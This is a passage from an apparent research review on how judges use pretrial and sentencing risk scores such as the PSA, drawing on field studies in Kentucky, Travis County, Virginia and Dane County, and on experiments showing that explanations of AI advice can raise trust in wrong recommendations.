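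Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of the PSA by Ben-Michael and colleagues that was more favorable to judges. It compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges working without them, who chose between release on a signature and a small or large cash bond. The PSA misclassified more defendants than the judges did and seemed unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail. Most judges in one city can therefore do worse than one tool while judges elsewhere do better than another, so an override rate alone doesn't show whether a court's decisions are good.

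### Why judges' own accounts may mislead

People often can't describe accurately how they reached a decision. Yacoby and colleagues add that judges have a particular reason to play down a tool's influence, because admitting it could make them seem less independent or less expert. P2 and P4 said they relied mainly on the details of the case, yet both described regularly deferring to the PSA. Judges who think aloud can report only the influences they notice.

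The recommendation itself could have such an influence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because they made leniency less risky for the judge. A judge influenced in this way could still honestly report thinking mostly about the charge.

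The setting can also affect whether judges overstate or understate the influence of the scores. A judge may want to sound independent when speaking privately to a researcher, but may want the authority of a validated tool in open court. The public statements that Esthappan heard probably overstated how much the scores mattered, and the eight judges' remarks may have understated it.

Judges' accounts can still be accurate, especially about which recorded facts they use. Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges in their study. The more and less successful judges rated the facts used by the tool as similarly important, as their decisions had suggested. The less successful judges placed much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more successful ones emphasized mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. In Pennsylvania, some judges said they ignored the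 new tool, and the sentencing commission's data supported them. The tool was meant to encourage judges to order certain reports, but its introduction hadn't changed how often they did so.

It is therefore reasonable to believe the eight judges when they say they look first at the charge and the record. Their claims that the scores had little effect on them are less reliable, and the study provides no way to check those claims.

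### The case for individual judgment

Many judges would object to treating a release decision as a test of who predicts best. In *Ghosting the Machine*, one judge said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", and about half of the judges worried that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity. A formerly incarcerated person who advised Pruss on the study raised the same concern, so it isn't only a way for judges to protect their authority.

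The law gives this objection considerable support. The federal bail statute requires judges to consider much that the PSA leaves out. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges had to consider a range of criteria and couldn't base their decisions on the offense alone. A judge who simply adopted a recommendation would be neglecting that duty. Starting with the charge at least means considering a legally relevant factor.

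The charge can also matter for reasons other than the chance of a new arrest. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of being arrested again, one probably for shoplifting and the other probably for attacking a former partner. The PSA's new-arrest score doesn't distinguish between them, but a judge responsible for protecting the partner should treat them differently. This is the best argument for P7's approach to domestic violence cases.

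Angelova and colleagues tested whether concern about serious crimes could explain the judges' poor results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. Most of these judges, then, were probably not accepting more missed hearings to prevent worse crimes. But the researchers used cost estimates for broad types of offense, which can't measure the danger to a particular victim who has told the judge about threats.

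Individual judgment also depends on generalizations about groups. A judge who distrusts an out-of-state address is predicting what this defendant will do from beliefs about other people with such addresses, usually without having counted how many of them came back to court. A duty to consider the individual is a good reason to read McGrath's discharge papers or listen to a frightened victim, but not to count a missed hearing twice or detain one person because someone else was arrested last week.

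## How far risk scores change judges' decisions over months and years

Several research groups have followed courts for months or years to see whether risk scores change what judges decide. The judges saw scores and recommendations but no counterfactual explanations, so the results can't confirm or contradict the 2022 finding. They do show how much the recommendations influence judges.

### Kentucky after 2011

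Kentucky has had some kind of pretrial risk formula since the 1970s, but its judges used it inconsistently. In 2011 the legislature made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. The law also made immediate release without a secured money bond the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, though judges could override that default.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson used more than a million criminal cases to study the effects of a Kentucky law requiring judges to consider risk scores. The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by about 13 percentage points soon after the law took effect, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016.

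The law had much less effect on how many people got out of jail. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. Within a couple of years, the rate was lower than before the law. Many of the people who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway, so the law saved them money without getting many more people released.

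The early rise in the release rate happened under an older tool. Judges in all 120 Kentucky counties began using the PSA on July 1, 2013, according to the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), so some of the later decline happened under the PSA. A new tool can change release rates by sorting defendants differently, even if judges trust it as much as the old one. But the release rate had fallen back to its earlier level within about two years of the law, so the switch probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

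After the PSA's first six months, the foundation announced that Kentucky had cut crime among defendants on pretrial release by nearly 15 percent while releasing more defendants. But the foundation had paid for the tool, and six months is too short to tell whether a change will last. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) cautions against crediting the PSA alone for changes in outcomes when a court made other reforms at the same time. Stevenson found less encouraging results for the 2011 law, with missed hearings and pretrial crime increasing along with releases.

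Stevenson says the effect faded because judges "returned to their previous habits", and Esthappan adds that officials had stopped pushing them to use the tool. Elections may also have played a part, since Kentucky's circuit judges must win them to keep their seats, which makes releasing someone politically riskier. Judges faced elections before 2011 too, so elections can't explain why releases first rose, but they could explain why judges gradually became more cautious again once the pressure to follow the law eased.

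Kentucky's judges also differed widely from one another. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others to almost none. The median judge granted it to 37 percent, departing from the default about two-thirds of the time. Departures were similarly common in Harris County, Texas. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges there rejected as many as 66 percent of the pretrial department's release recommendations.

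### Travis County's first two months

A newer study from Texas, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025), found a much faster decline. It relies on Travis County having introduced its risk assessment policy overnight. Defendants who came to court just before and just after the change should have been much alike, so a sudden difference in their treatment was probably due to the policy.

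Bonds that required no money increased by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. These are relative changes, so if 60 in 100 defendants had been getting such bonds, about 64 would have gotten them after the change. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime by defendants awaiting trial didn't increase, though there were some signs of an increase in nonviolent crime.

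This design gives the strongest evidence close to the starting date. The cases, the staff and the jail's capacity may all change in later months, making it harder to tell which of these affected the judges. The initial effect is therefore more certain than the reason it disappeared. Judges may have lost interest in the scores or learned when to discount them.

### Virginia and the defendants on either side of a cutoff

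In July 2002, Virginia began using a risk assessment tool for sentencing, rather than bail, to identify the 25 percent of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail to a lighter punishment. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. If the defendant's score was low enough, the official who filled in the worksheets ticked a box on the cover sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A judge who wanted the exact score had to look for it in the pages behind the cover sheet.

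According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, Virginia judges rejected 57 percent of the recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of the recommendations against it. So diversion was 16 percentage points more common for people recommended for it than for people who weren't. That difference isn't a good measure of the tool's influence, because people with low scores tend to have shorter records, and judges would have treated many of them more leniently anyway.

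Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, dealt with this problem by using regression discontinuity. The method compares people whose scores fall just below a cutoff with people whose scores fall just above it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only one gets the recommendation. A sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is therefore probably due to the recommendation. Their equation was:

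Y = α + β₁S + β₂H + β₃(S × H) + β₄X + ε

Y is the outcome, such as whether the defendant went to jail or prison. S is the risk score, measured from the cutoff, and H is 1 for a defendant above the cutoff and 0 for one below it. X stands for other facts such as age and offense, and ε for everything unmeasured. Sentences may get gradually harsher as scores rise, and β₁ and β₃ capture that slope on each side of the cutoff. β₂ is the size of the jump at the cutoff, which is the quantity of interest.

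The method fails if officials adjust scores to put defendants they favor below the cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this and found none. Age, past convictions and the guidelines' recommended sentence all changed smoothly across the cutoff.

The tick clearly affected sentencing. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) reports a difference of about 1.75 months using another measure of sentences, compared with an average sentence of just under 11 months.

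Incarceration among the eligible defendants stayed the same. Judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion. Some may have had nowhere to send people, since diversion is more common in counties with alternatives such as mental health treatment. Judges also seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. Defendants without one received harsher sentences, which offset any leniency toward low scorers.

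Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, and defendants just above its first cutoff got sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it. But after the state adopted the tool, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges took an empty box on the form as a sign of low risk, which gave them political cover for leniency. Several judges told the researchers that a low score worked as a second opinion they could point to if a lenient sentence went wrong.

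Crime didn't fall either. The 2019 paper reports a statistically significant increase of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. In the 2023 appendix, the estimate is 0.8 points and no longer significant. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

One reason may be that the tool gave judges little useful information. Its AUC was 0.579, only slightly better than chance (0.5). Stevenson and Doleac's machine learning model used much more information but reached only 0.591. Among people convicted of similar nonviolent offenses, it is hard to predict who will commit another felony. Judges also had aims besides preventing crime, and were reluctant to imprison young people whom the tool rated as high risk.

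The 2019 paper also reports that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and that this suggests they didn't find the scores useful. The abstract of the 2024 version doesn't repeat this point and instead emphasizes the judges' other aims. The evidence that the scores' influence faded is therefore weaker for Virginia than for Kentucky or Travis County.

It's also unclear how much the Virginia data reflect judges' behavior rather than lawyers'. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and in many of these the prosecutor and defense lawyer had negotiated the sentence. About 30 percent of the defendants who seemed eligible had no risk assessment, and the state's sentencing commission said officials were more likely to skip it when the lawyers had agreed on a sentence. Scores could lose influence because lawyers stop using them, even if judges' opinions of them don't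 change.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

The studies so far relied on natural comparisons in court records, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the first appearances at which judges received the PSA report. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) presented an early analysis of this trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, later used interim data on 1,891 cases to examine whether the PSA improved judges' decisions.

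The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and the local matrix recommended one of the two. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, so they could check how often judges' decisions matched advice the judges had not seen. The percentages in the next table come from the paper's counts, and the last three rows were calculated for this report.

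| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail imposed when cash bail was recommended | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail imposed when a signature bond was recommended | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail imposed overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges' decisions agreed with the recommendation in about 70 percent of the cases where they had not seen it. The 70 percent quoted earlier from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review matches the rate in these hearings, not in those where judges had the report. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one more case in 18.

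Judges who saw the recommendations imposed cash bail more often on people for whom the matrix advised it and slightly less often on everyone else, so its overall use barely changed. Virginia's tool similarly shifted harsher treatment from some defendants to others without reducing it overall.

This reshuffling would still be worthwhile if it made decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. The first is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and the second is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. As in the earlier studies, nobody can count the second kind directly.

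Randomization gets around this. Let F be the percentage of all defendants who got a signature bond and failed, and S the percentage who got one and succeeded. Let T be the percentage who would have succeeded if everyone had got a signature bond. The people wrongly given cash bail are then T − S, and the total error rate is:

Error rate = F + (T − S)

Nobody knows T. But the researchers assigned cases at random, so T should be about the same whether or not the judge saw the recommendation, and it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

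Difference in error rates = (F₁ − S₁) − (F₀ − S₀)

The 1 marks cases where the judge saw the recommendation, and the 0 marks the rest. Suppose that without the recommendation, 75 of 100 defendants get signature bonds, of whom 15 fail and 60 succeed. With it, 75 still get signature bonds, but 13 fail and 62 succeed. The difference is (13 − 62) − (15 − 60), or −4, so judges who saw the recommendation would make four fewer errors per 100 defendants. They would give signature bonds to two fewer defendants who would fail and deny them to two fewer who would succeed.

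In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement, and the error rate was essentially unchanged. Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more errors than the judges made. The researchers could only calculate a range for the difference, because the court never followed the recommendations automatically, but the increase was significant for missed hearings and new violent crime. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, but that paper dates from October 2024 and language models have improved greatly since.

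The trial is the best evidence available on how much the PSA changes a judge's decision, but it has weaknesses. The same court handled cases with and without the report. A judge who often sees the PSA may start to anticipate it and be influenced even in cases without a report, which would make the measured effect too small. The error rate also treats an unnecessary cash bail as being as bad as a missed hearing, and many people would disagree. The figures are averages for the period covered by the data, so they don't show whether the PSA's influence grew or faded.

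If seeing the recommendation changes only about one decision in 18, an explanation that only helped judges decide how far to trust the recommendation could not make much difference.

### Race and uneven use of the scores

Risk scores can affect racial gaps even when people with the same record get the same score, because judges decide when to follow the scores. Albright found that lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants in receiving lenient bail, even among people with identical scores. The gap arose because decision-makers varied in how closely they followed the recommendations.

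This can happen even if no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose judges in two counties release half of all low-risk defendants, and a new tool recommends releasing all of them. Judges in the first county start releasing 80 percent, while judges in the second ignore the tool and stay at 50 percent. If three-quarters of the white defendants but only a quarter of the Black defendants live in the first county, the overall release rate becomes 72.5 percent for white defendants and 57.5 percent for Black defendants. The tool has created a 15-point gap between people with the same score.

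Stevenson found that risk assessment in Kentucky had no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for different regional trends. That adjustment makes sense for testing whether the tool made judges in a given place treat Black defendants worse. But the adjusted result doesn't capture Black defendants who stay in jail because their local judges ignored a recommendation that judges elsewhere followed.

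In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities in sentencing, though they couldn't rule out an increase of up to about 12 percent in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. They did find that disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

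The appendix gives an idea of how large such differences were across the state. The percentages below are converted from its statistical estimates.

| Defendants compared | How much longer Black defendants' sentences were |
|---|---|
| Same risk score | 27% |
| Same risk score and same guidelines sentence | 15% |
| Same risk score, guidelines sentence and judge | 12% |

The gap shrinks by almost half when the comparison accounts for the seriousness of the case, and a little more when it is limited to cases before the same judge. Facts missing from the data could explain some of the remaining gap. But a hidden difference in risk is unlikely to explain it, because the gap stayed almost the same when Stevenson and Doleac added a second risk score that used race as one of its predictors.

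Some of the tool's inputs also disadvantaged Black defendants. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants facing the same recommended sentence. Past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to this difference. Virginia later dropped the socioeconomic factors, and Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the change affected racial disparities.

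### Scores in controlled experiments

Experiments with invented cases can show how risk scores affect judges' thinking more directly than field studies can. One such study, which Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice* summarizes, gave practicing judges descriptions of defendants to sentence, with or without risk assessment information. Judges were more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant when they had this information.

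The researchers suggest that the score shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime. A judge may see poverty as a reason for mercy when thinking about blame, but as a sign of risk when thinking about future crime. The result held regardless of the judge's sex, race, politics or jurisdiction. If this happens in real courts, a score can influence a judge who never follows its recommendation, and a study that measures only how often judges agree with the score would miss that influence.

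The effect may be weaker in bail cases, where the law already requires judges to think about the future. It would also be harder to notice, because a judge who is already thinking about risk can see poverty as a sign of risk without a score.

In experiments, lay people were bad at judging how accurate a risk assessment was, didn't rely on it more when it performed better, and responded to it in biased ways. Judges have much more experience of criminal cases, but they also rarely learn how accurate a tool has been.

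### Fading use and automation bias

Some judges could be deferring too much to risk scores (automation bias), even though the evidence from Kentucky and Travis County suggests that judges soon go back to their old habits. Both studies measure averages, in which opposite mistakes can cancel out. If half the judges in a court ignored every score and half followed every score, the court would look moderately independent.

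The direction of the change also matters. The changes that faded in Kentucky and Travis County were toward leniency, and release rates would fall in the same way if judges kept following every recommendation to detain but stopped following recommendations to release. In Dane County, advice to impose cash bail raised its use by about 8 percentage points, while advice to grant a signature bond lowered it by about 3. The difference between those effects could be due to chance. Albright's earlier result suggests that judges can also respond strongly to lenient advice, since lenient recommendations made leniency considerably more common in marginal cases.

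None of the field studies directly tests whether judges follow advice when it is wrong, though the Dane County study comes closest. Judges there moved toward the recommendations without becoming more accurate, so the decisions they changed were, on balance, no better than the ones they would have made alone. They may have given the advice slightly too much weight, or the advice may have been about as good as their own judgment in close cases.

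How much people defer to a risk tool may depend more on their job than on the tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes US immigration officers who almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, and its author knows of no court where judges deferred that much. The article suggests the officers lacked the independence to disagree. Judges can reject a recommendation without permission, and the override rates in Kentucky and Virginia show that many do so most of the time.

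States that want a lasting change have sometimes taken the decision away from judges. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) studied a Kentucky program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses without bail. The program cut their total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. New Jersey's jail population also fell sharply after the state adopted risk assessment, but this was part of a much wider bail reform, under governors who supported the reform and appointed the judges.

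## What experiments with other people show about explanations of AI advice

Yacoby and colleagues suspected that legal training led the judges to misread the counterfactual explanations and then ignore them. Experiments with people who lack that training can only partly test this idea, because most used other tasks and other kinds of explanation. In these experiments, explanations rarely improved people's decisions. In several, they made people more willing to accept wrong advice, a problem the judges' study wasn't designed to detect.

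### Three ways an explanation can fail

A reader can misunderstand an explanation, as the judges did at first, or understand it and ignore it, as they did later. An explanation can also make advice look more reliable than it is, so people accept incorrect advice they would otherwise have rejected. Researchers call accepting incorrect advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance.

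When a study reports only how often people were right, readers can't always tell whether those people ignored an explanation or trusted it too much. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The table compares people who see only the answers with people who also see explanations, using invented numbers.

| | Answers only | Explanations ignored | Explanations raise trust |
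|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 82 | 82 | 82 |

In the last column, the explanations changed eight decisions, improving four and worsening four. To detect this, researchers have to know which advice was wrong and count how often people accepted it. Ibrahim and colleagues found the benefit of varied counterfactuals only because they looked at the model's mistakes separately.

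Misunderstandings can push decisions in either direction, so researchers have to ask participants comprehension questions or have them think aloud to find them. The judges' study was good at detecting misunderstanding because it used this kind of method. It couldn't measure overreliance, because the defendants were fictional and there were no outcomes to show which recommendations were wrong.

### Predicting risk with a list of reasons

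*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the judges' task among those that had lowered expectations for explanations by 2022. The experiment ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Ben Green later worked on the judges' study. In the pretrial half, 1,156 people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. In the other half, 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person assessed 40 real cases, giving a risk from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

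Some participants saw only a short profile of each defendant or borrower. Others also saw a model's prediction, and a further group saw the prediction with a list of the facts that had pushed it notably up or down. The pretrial model had an AUC of 0.66, similar to the PSA's. Green and Chen scored every prediction with this formula:

Score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. Someone who predicts a 30 percent risk scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

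In the pretrial cases, people without the model scored 0.750 on average, people who saw its prediction scored 0.774, and the model itself scored 0.803. Adding the list of reasons to the prediction made no statistically significant difference to people's scores in either the pretrial or the loan cases. Green and Chen had hoped the list would stop people from double counting facts by showing which ones the model had already considered. If it did, the effect was too small to improve their scores noticeably.

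The researchers also tested whether people relied on the model more when its predictions were better. They measured its influence on each answer:

Influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here p is the participant's prediction, r is the model's, and b is the average prediction for the same case by people who hadn't seen the model. If people without the model put a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average and the model puts it at 50 percent, the model's influence on a participant who answers 40 percent is 0.5.

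Green and Chen ran ten tests of whether people rely more on a model's predictions when those predictions are better, covering five ways of presenting the model in both loan and pretrial decisions. Only people who saw explanations while assessing loans did so. People who saw explanations while assessing defendants relied on the model less when its predictions were better. The explanations probably didn't cause this, because people who saw the pretrial prediction alone showed the same pattern.

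The test was hard to pass. If a model gives a defendant a 30 percent risk and he then misses court, the prediction gets a low score even if 30 percent was the best possible estimate. Participants couldn't have known in advance which predictions would be unlucky. That could explain why their reliance on the model didn't follow its accuracy, but not why they relied on it more when it was less accurate.

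Explanations didn't remove racial bias either. When the model predicted a higher risk than people had estimated without it, its influence on people who saw the prediction alone was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. People who saw explanations still tended to predict higher risk than the model did for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The racial gaps were smallest among people who made their own prediction before seeing the model's. That group also had the best pretrial score, 0.782, so predicting first helped more than seeing explanations did.

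Another group learned the actual outcome after each prediction. Their pretrial score was 0.751, about the same as with no model. The outcomes were all-or-nothing, and many participants began to predict as if the risks were too. After the first case, predictions of exactly 0 percent became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial setting. Like the judges, these participants drew the wrong conclusion from accurate information, so legal training can't be the only reason people misread information about a risk tool. Their mistake was different, though, from taking a hypothetical conviction for a real one.

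### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

In an earlier experiment, explanations seemed to affect people much like a claim that the model was accurate. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are very bad at this, while the researchers' model was right 87 percent of the time. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for correct answers.

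Seeing the ten words that mattered most to the model, without its prediction, helped participants only slightly. Accuracy rose from roughly 51 percent with no help to 62 percent when participants saw the prediction without an explanation, and to 75 percent when they were also told that the model was 87 percent accurate. Pairing the prediction with highlighted words instead of the accuracy statement had a similar effect.

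People may have used the highlighted words to check the verdict, or may just have been impressed that the model could highlight any. Participants also trusted the verdict more when it came with any statement about accuracy, even one that suggested the model was poor, which supports the second explanation. Yacoby and colleagues also cite the experiment as evidence that explanations can increase trust even when they don't accurately represent how the algorithm works. Participants did use some judgment, though, and followed correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones.

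In the hotel experiment, trusting the model more was a good strategy because the model was much better at the task than people were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this was true of many encouraging studies. They reviewed studies of loan defaults, nutrition, low blood oxygen and other subjects, and in each one the AI alone would have done better than people using its advice. In the nutrition study, for example, people were right 46 percent of the time, the AI 75 percent, and people with the AI's help 74 percent. An explanation that only persuaded people to defer to the AI would have looked like a success.

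Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw explanations. These were highlighted influential words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

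People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence didn't significantly improve their performance. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the last column of the table above. Yacoby and colleagues cite a 2021 study of clinicians by Jacobs and colleagues as evidence that explanations can increase trust even in incorrect recommendations, so professional experience doesn't seem to protect people reliably against this effect.

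The judges responded differently, perhaps partly because of when they saw the explanation. Participants in the other experiments saw the advice and the explanation together, before answering. The judges had already defended an answer aloud, so the explanation had less chance to persuade them.

The judges' explanations also didn't argue for the recommendation. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues compared highlighting only the words that supported the AI's answer with highlighting the words for and against it. Highlighting both raised trust in wrong answers less than highlighting only the supporting words did. The researchers suggest that seeing both sides made people consider alternatives. In one beer review, a reader who saw only the supporting words could easily have stopped at the positive first sentence and missed the negative ending. Jay McGrath's explanation is closer to the two-sided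 version, because it lists facts that would have led to other recommendations and doesn't argue for option D.

More trust in a risk tool would improve a court's decisions only if the tool is better at the task than the judge. A persuasive explanation could therefore improve decisions in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the tool did better than most judges, but make them worse in Dane County, where the tool did worse.

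### When an explanation makes checking worthwhile

The most important evidence in favor of explanations comes from experiments with maze puzzles. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that earlier studies had found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is no easier than estimating them from a photograph of the meal. People who want to save effort then have no reason to look closely at the explanation.

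Suppose a correct answer to a maze is worth 20 points and an AI is right 80 percent of the time. Accepting its answer takes no effort and earns 16 points on average. Solving the maze yourself always gives the right answer, but the effort is equivalent to losing 1 point for an easy maze and 8 points for a hard one. You can also check the AI's explanation and solve the maze yourself only if you find a mistake. That takes the effort of checking plus, one time in five, the effort of solving.

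| Maze and explanation | Accept the advice | Solve the maze | Check the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, checking costs 1 | 16 | 19 | 18.8 |
| Hard maze, checking costs 1 | 16 | 12 | 17.4 |
| Hard maze, checking costs 6 | 16 | 12 | 12.4 |

On the easy maze, people do best to ignore the AI and solve the maze themselves, so the explanation makes no difference. On the hard maze, someone without an explanation should accept the AI's advice, even though they will be wrong one time in five. With an explanation that takes little effort to use, they do better to check the advice, because they can catch those mistakes. If using the explanation takes too much effort, they are still better off accepting the advice.

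More generally, let V be the value of a correct answer, p the chance that the AI is right, c the cost of solving the maze, and k the cost of checking. Checking earns V − k − (1 − p)c, and accepting the advice earns pV. Checking is therefore better than accepting when:

k < (1 − p)(V − c)

For the hard maze, this gives 0.2 × (20 − 8), or 2.4 points. People have more reason to check when the answer is more valuable and less when the AI is more accurate, so a very accurate AI can discourage them from looking for its few mistakes.

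Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions, the AI's proposed path was highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced overreliance and made people more accurate on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but it didn't reduce overreliance on small or medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes too. When they replaced the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right", overreliance was as high as with no explanation. When they colored the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

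People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, participants chose between 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and a smaller payment for one with an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. They seem to have recognized which explanations would save them work.

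These results show that overreliance isn't inevitable, but they depend on people being able to tell from the explanation whether the advice is right. Anyone who traces a path and sees that it crosses a wall knows that the answer is wrong. People couldn't detect a mistake this way from McGrath's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that some explanations, including those based on contrasting examples, don't necessarily show whether a prediction is correct.

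Their account therefore supports the view that the judges set the counterfactuals aside because they couldn't use them to check the recommendation. That reason would apply equally to people without legal training. The stakes in a bail hearing are far higher than 50 cents, which should encourage checking, but a judge with a few minutes per case has little time for it. The maze studies didn't test decisions with serious consequences, and Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to such decisions.

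### Public defenders who didn't use a sentencing predictor

Lawyers can ignore useful predictions even when they aren't the ones making the decision. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders new software that predicted the sentences their clients would receive. The defenders had said beforehand that they were very interested, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure whether it affected sentencing.

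The researchers found in interviews that lawyers needed a very good reason to change their routines and doubted that the software would help enough. Some distrusted an algorithm that lacked some of their information, even though its predictions were better than their intuition. The judges who wanted police reports and victims' statements had a similar objection to the PSA. Having information that an algorithm lacks is a good reason to adjust its prediction, but not a reason to skip reading it. Ethical questions about how to design the algorithm also made some lawyers less willing to trust and use it.

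The experiment tested whether lawyers would use predictions, so it can't show what they would have done with explanations. But it casts doubt on the idea that the judges ignored the explanations only because they had to decide about the actual defendant. A defender has no such reason to reject a forecast of what a judge will do, and could use it when advising a client whether to accept a plea bargain. The defenders still mostly didn't use the software, so a judge's sense of duty may be only one of several reasons why legal professionals ignore algorithmic information.

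The judge known as P4 could imagine using counterfactuals to guide questions in court. That interest may not lead to use, since the defenders' interest was a poor guide to what they did once they had the software. P4's idea might still be good, but only a test in a working courtroom could show whether judges would find time for it.

### Written arguments and language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. The logic questions in Bansal and colleagues' study give some reason for caution. People answering them saw written arguments, and the explanations again brought no significant improvement. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that even explanations written by humans seemed to increase reliance on right and wrong advice alike. Prose also takes more effort to check than a highlighted path. If a language model explained a PSA score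 in a paragraph, a judge would have to compare each statement with the defendant's record, but a persuasive paragraph might make checking seem unnecessary.

Courts already face this problem with other kinds of AI writing. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI, which tell lawyers to understand a tool's limits and review its output carefully. He argues that nobody can follow them properly without knowing how often the tools fail at a given legal task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how easily lawyers notice the failures. Such evidence is needed now because more than 60 percent of the 112 federal judges who answered a recent survey use at least one AI tool.

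Williams distinguishes errors in what a tool has written from errors in what it has left out. An invented court case is the first kind, like a maze solution that goes through a wall, and a lawyer can catch it by looking the case up. Yet a public database lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal work. Some lawyers evidently skip even this easy check, so making advice easy to verify isn't always enough.

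An omission is much harder to find. If a draft leaves out the most important precedent, the lawyer can discover this only by redoing the research that the tool was supposed to save. Similarly, an explanation of McGrath's risk score could accurately describe his missed hearings and his incarceration without mentioning that the PSA does not account for why he missed court. A judge who checked every sentence against the record would find no mistake, and might never ask about the hospital.

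## How explanations for judges could be designed and tested

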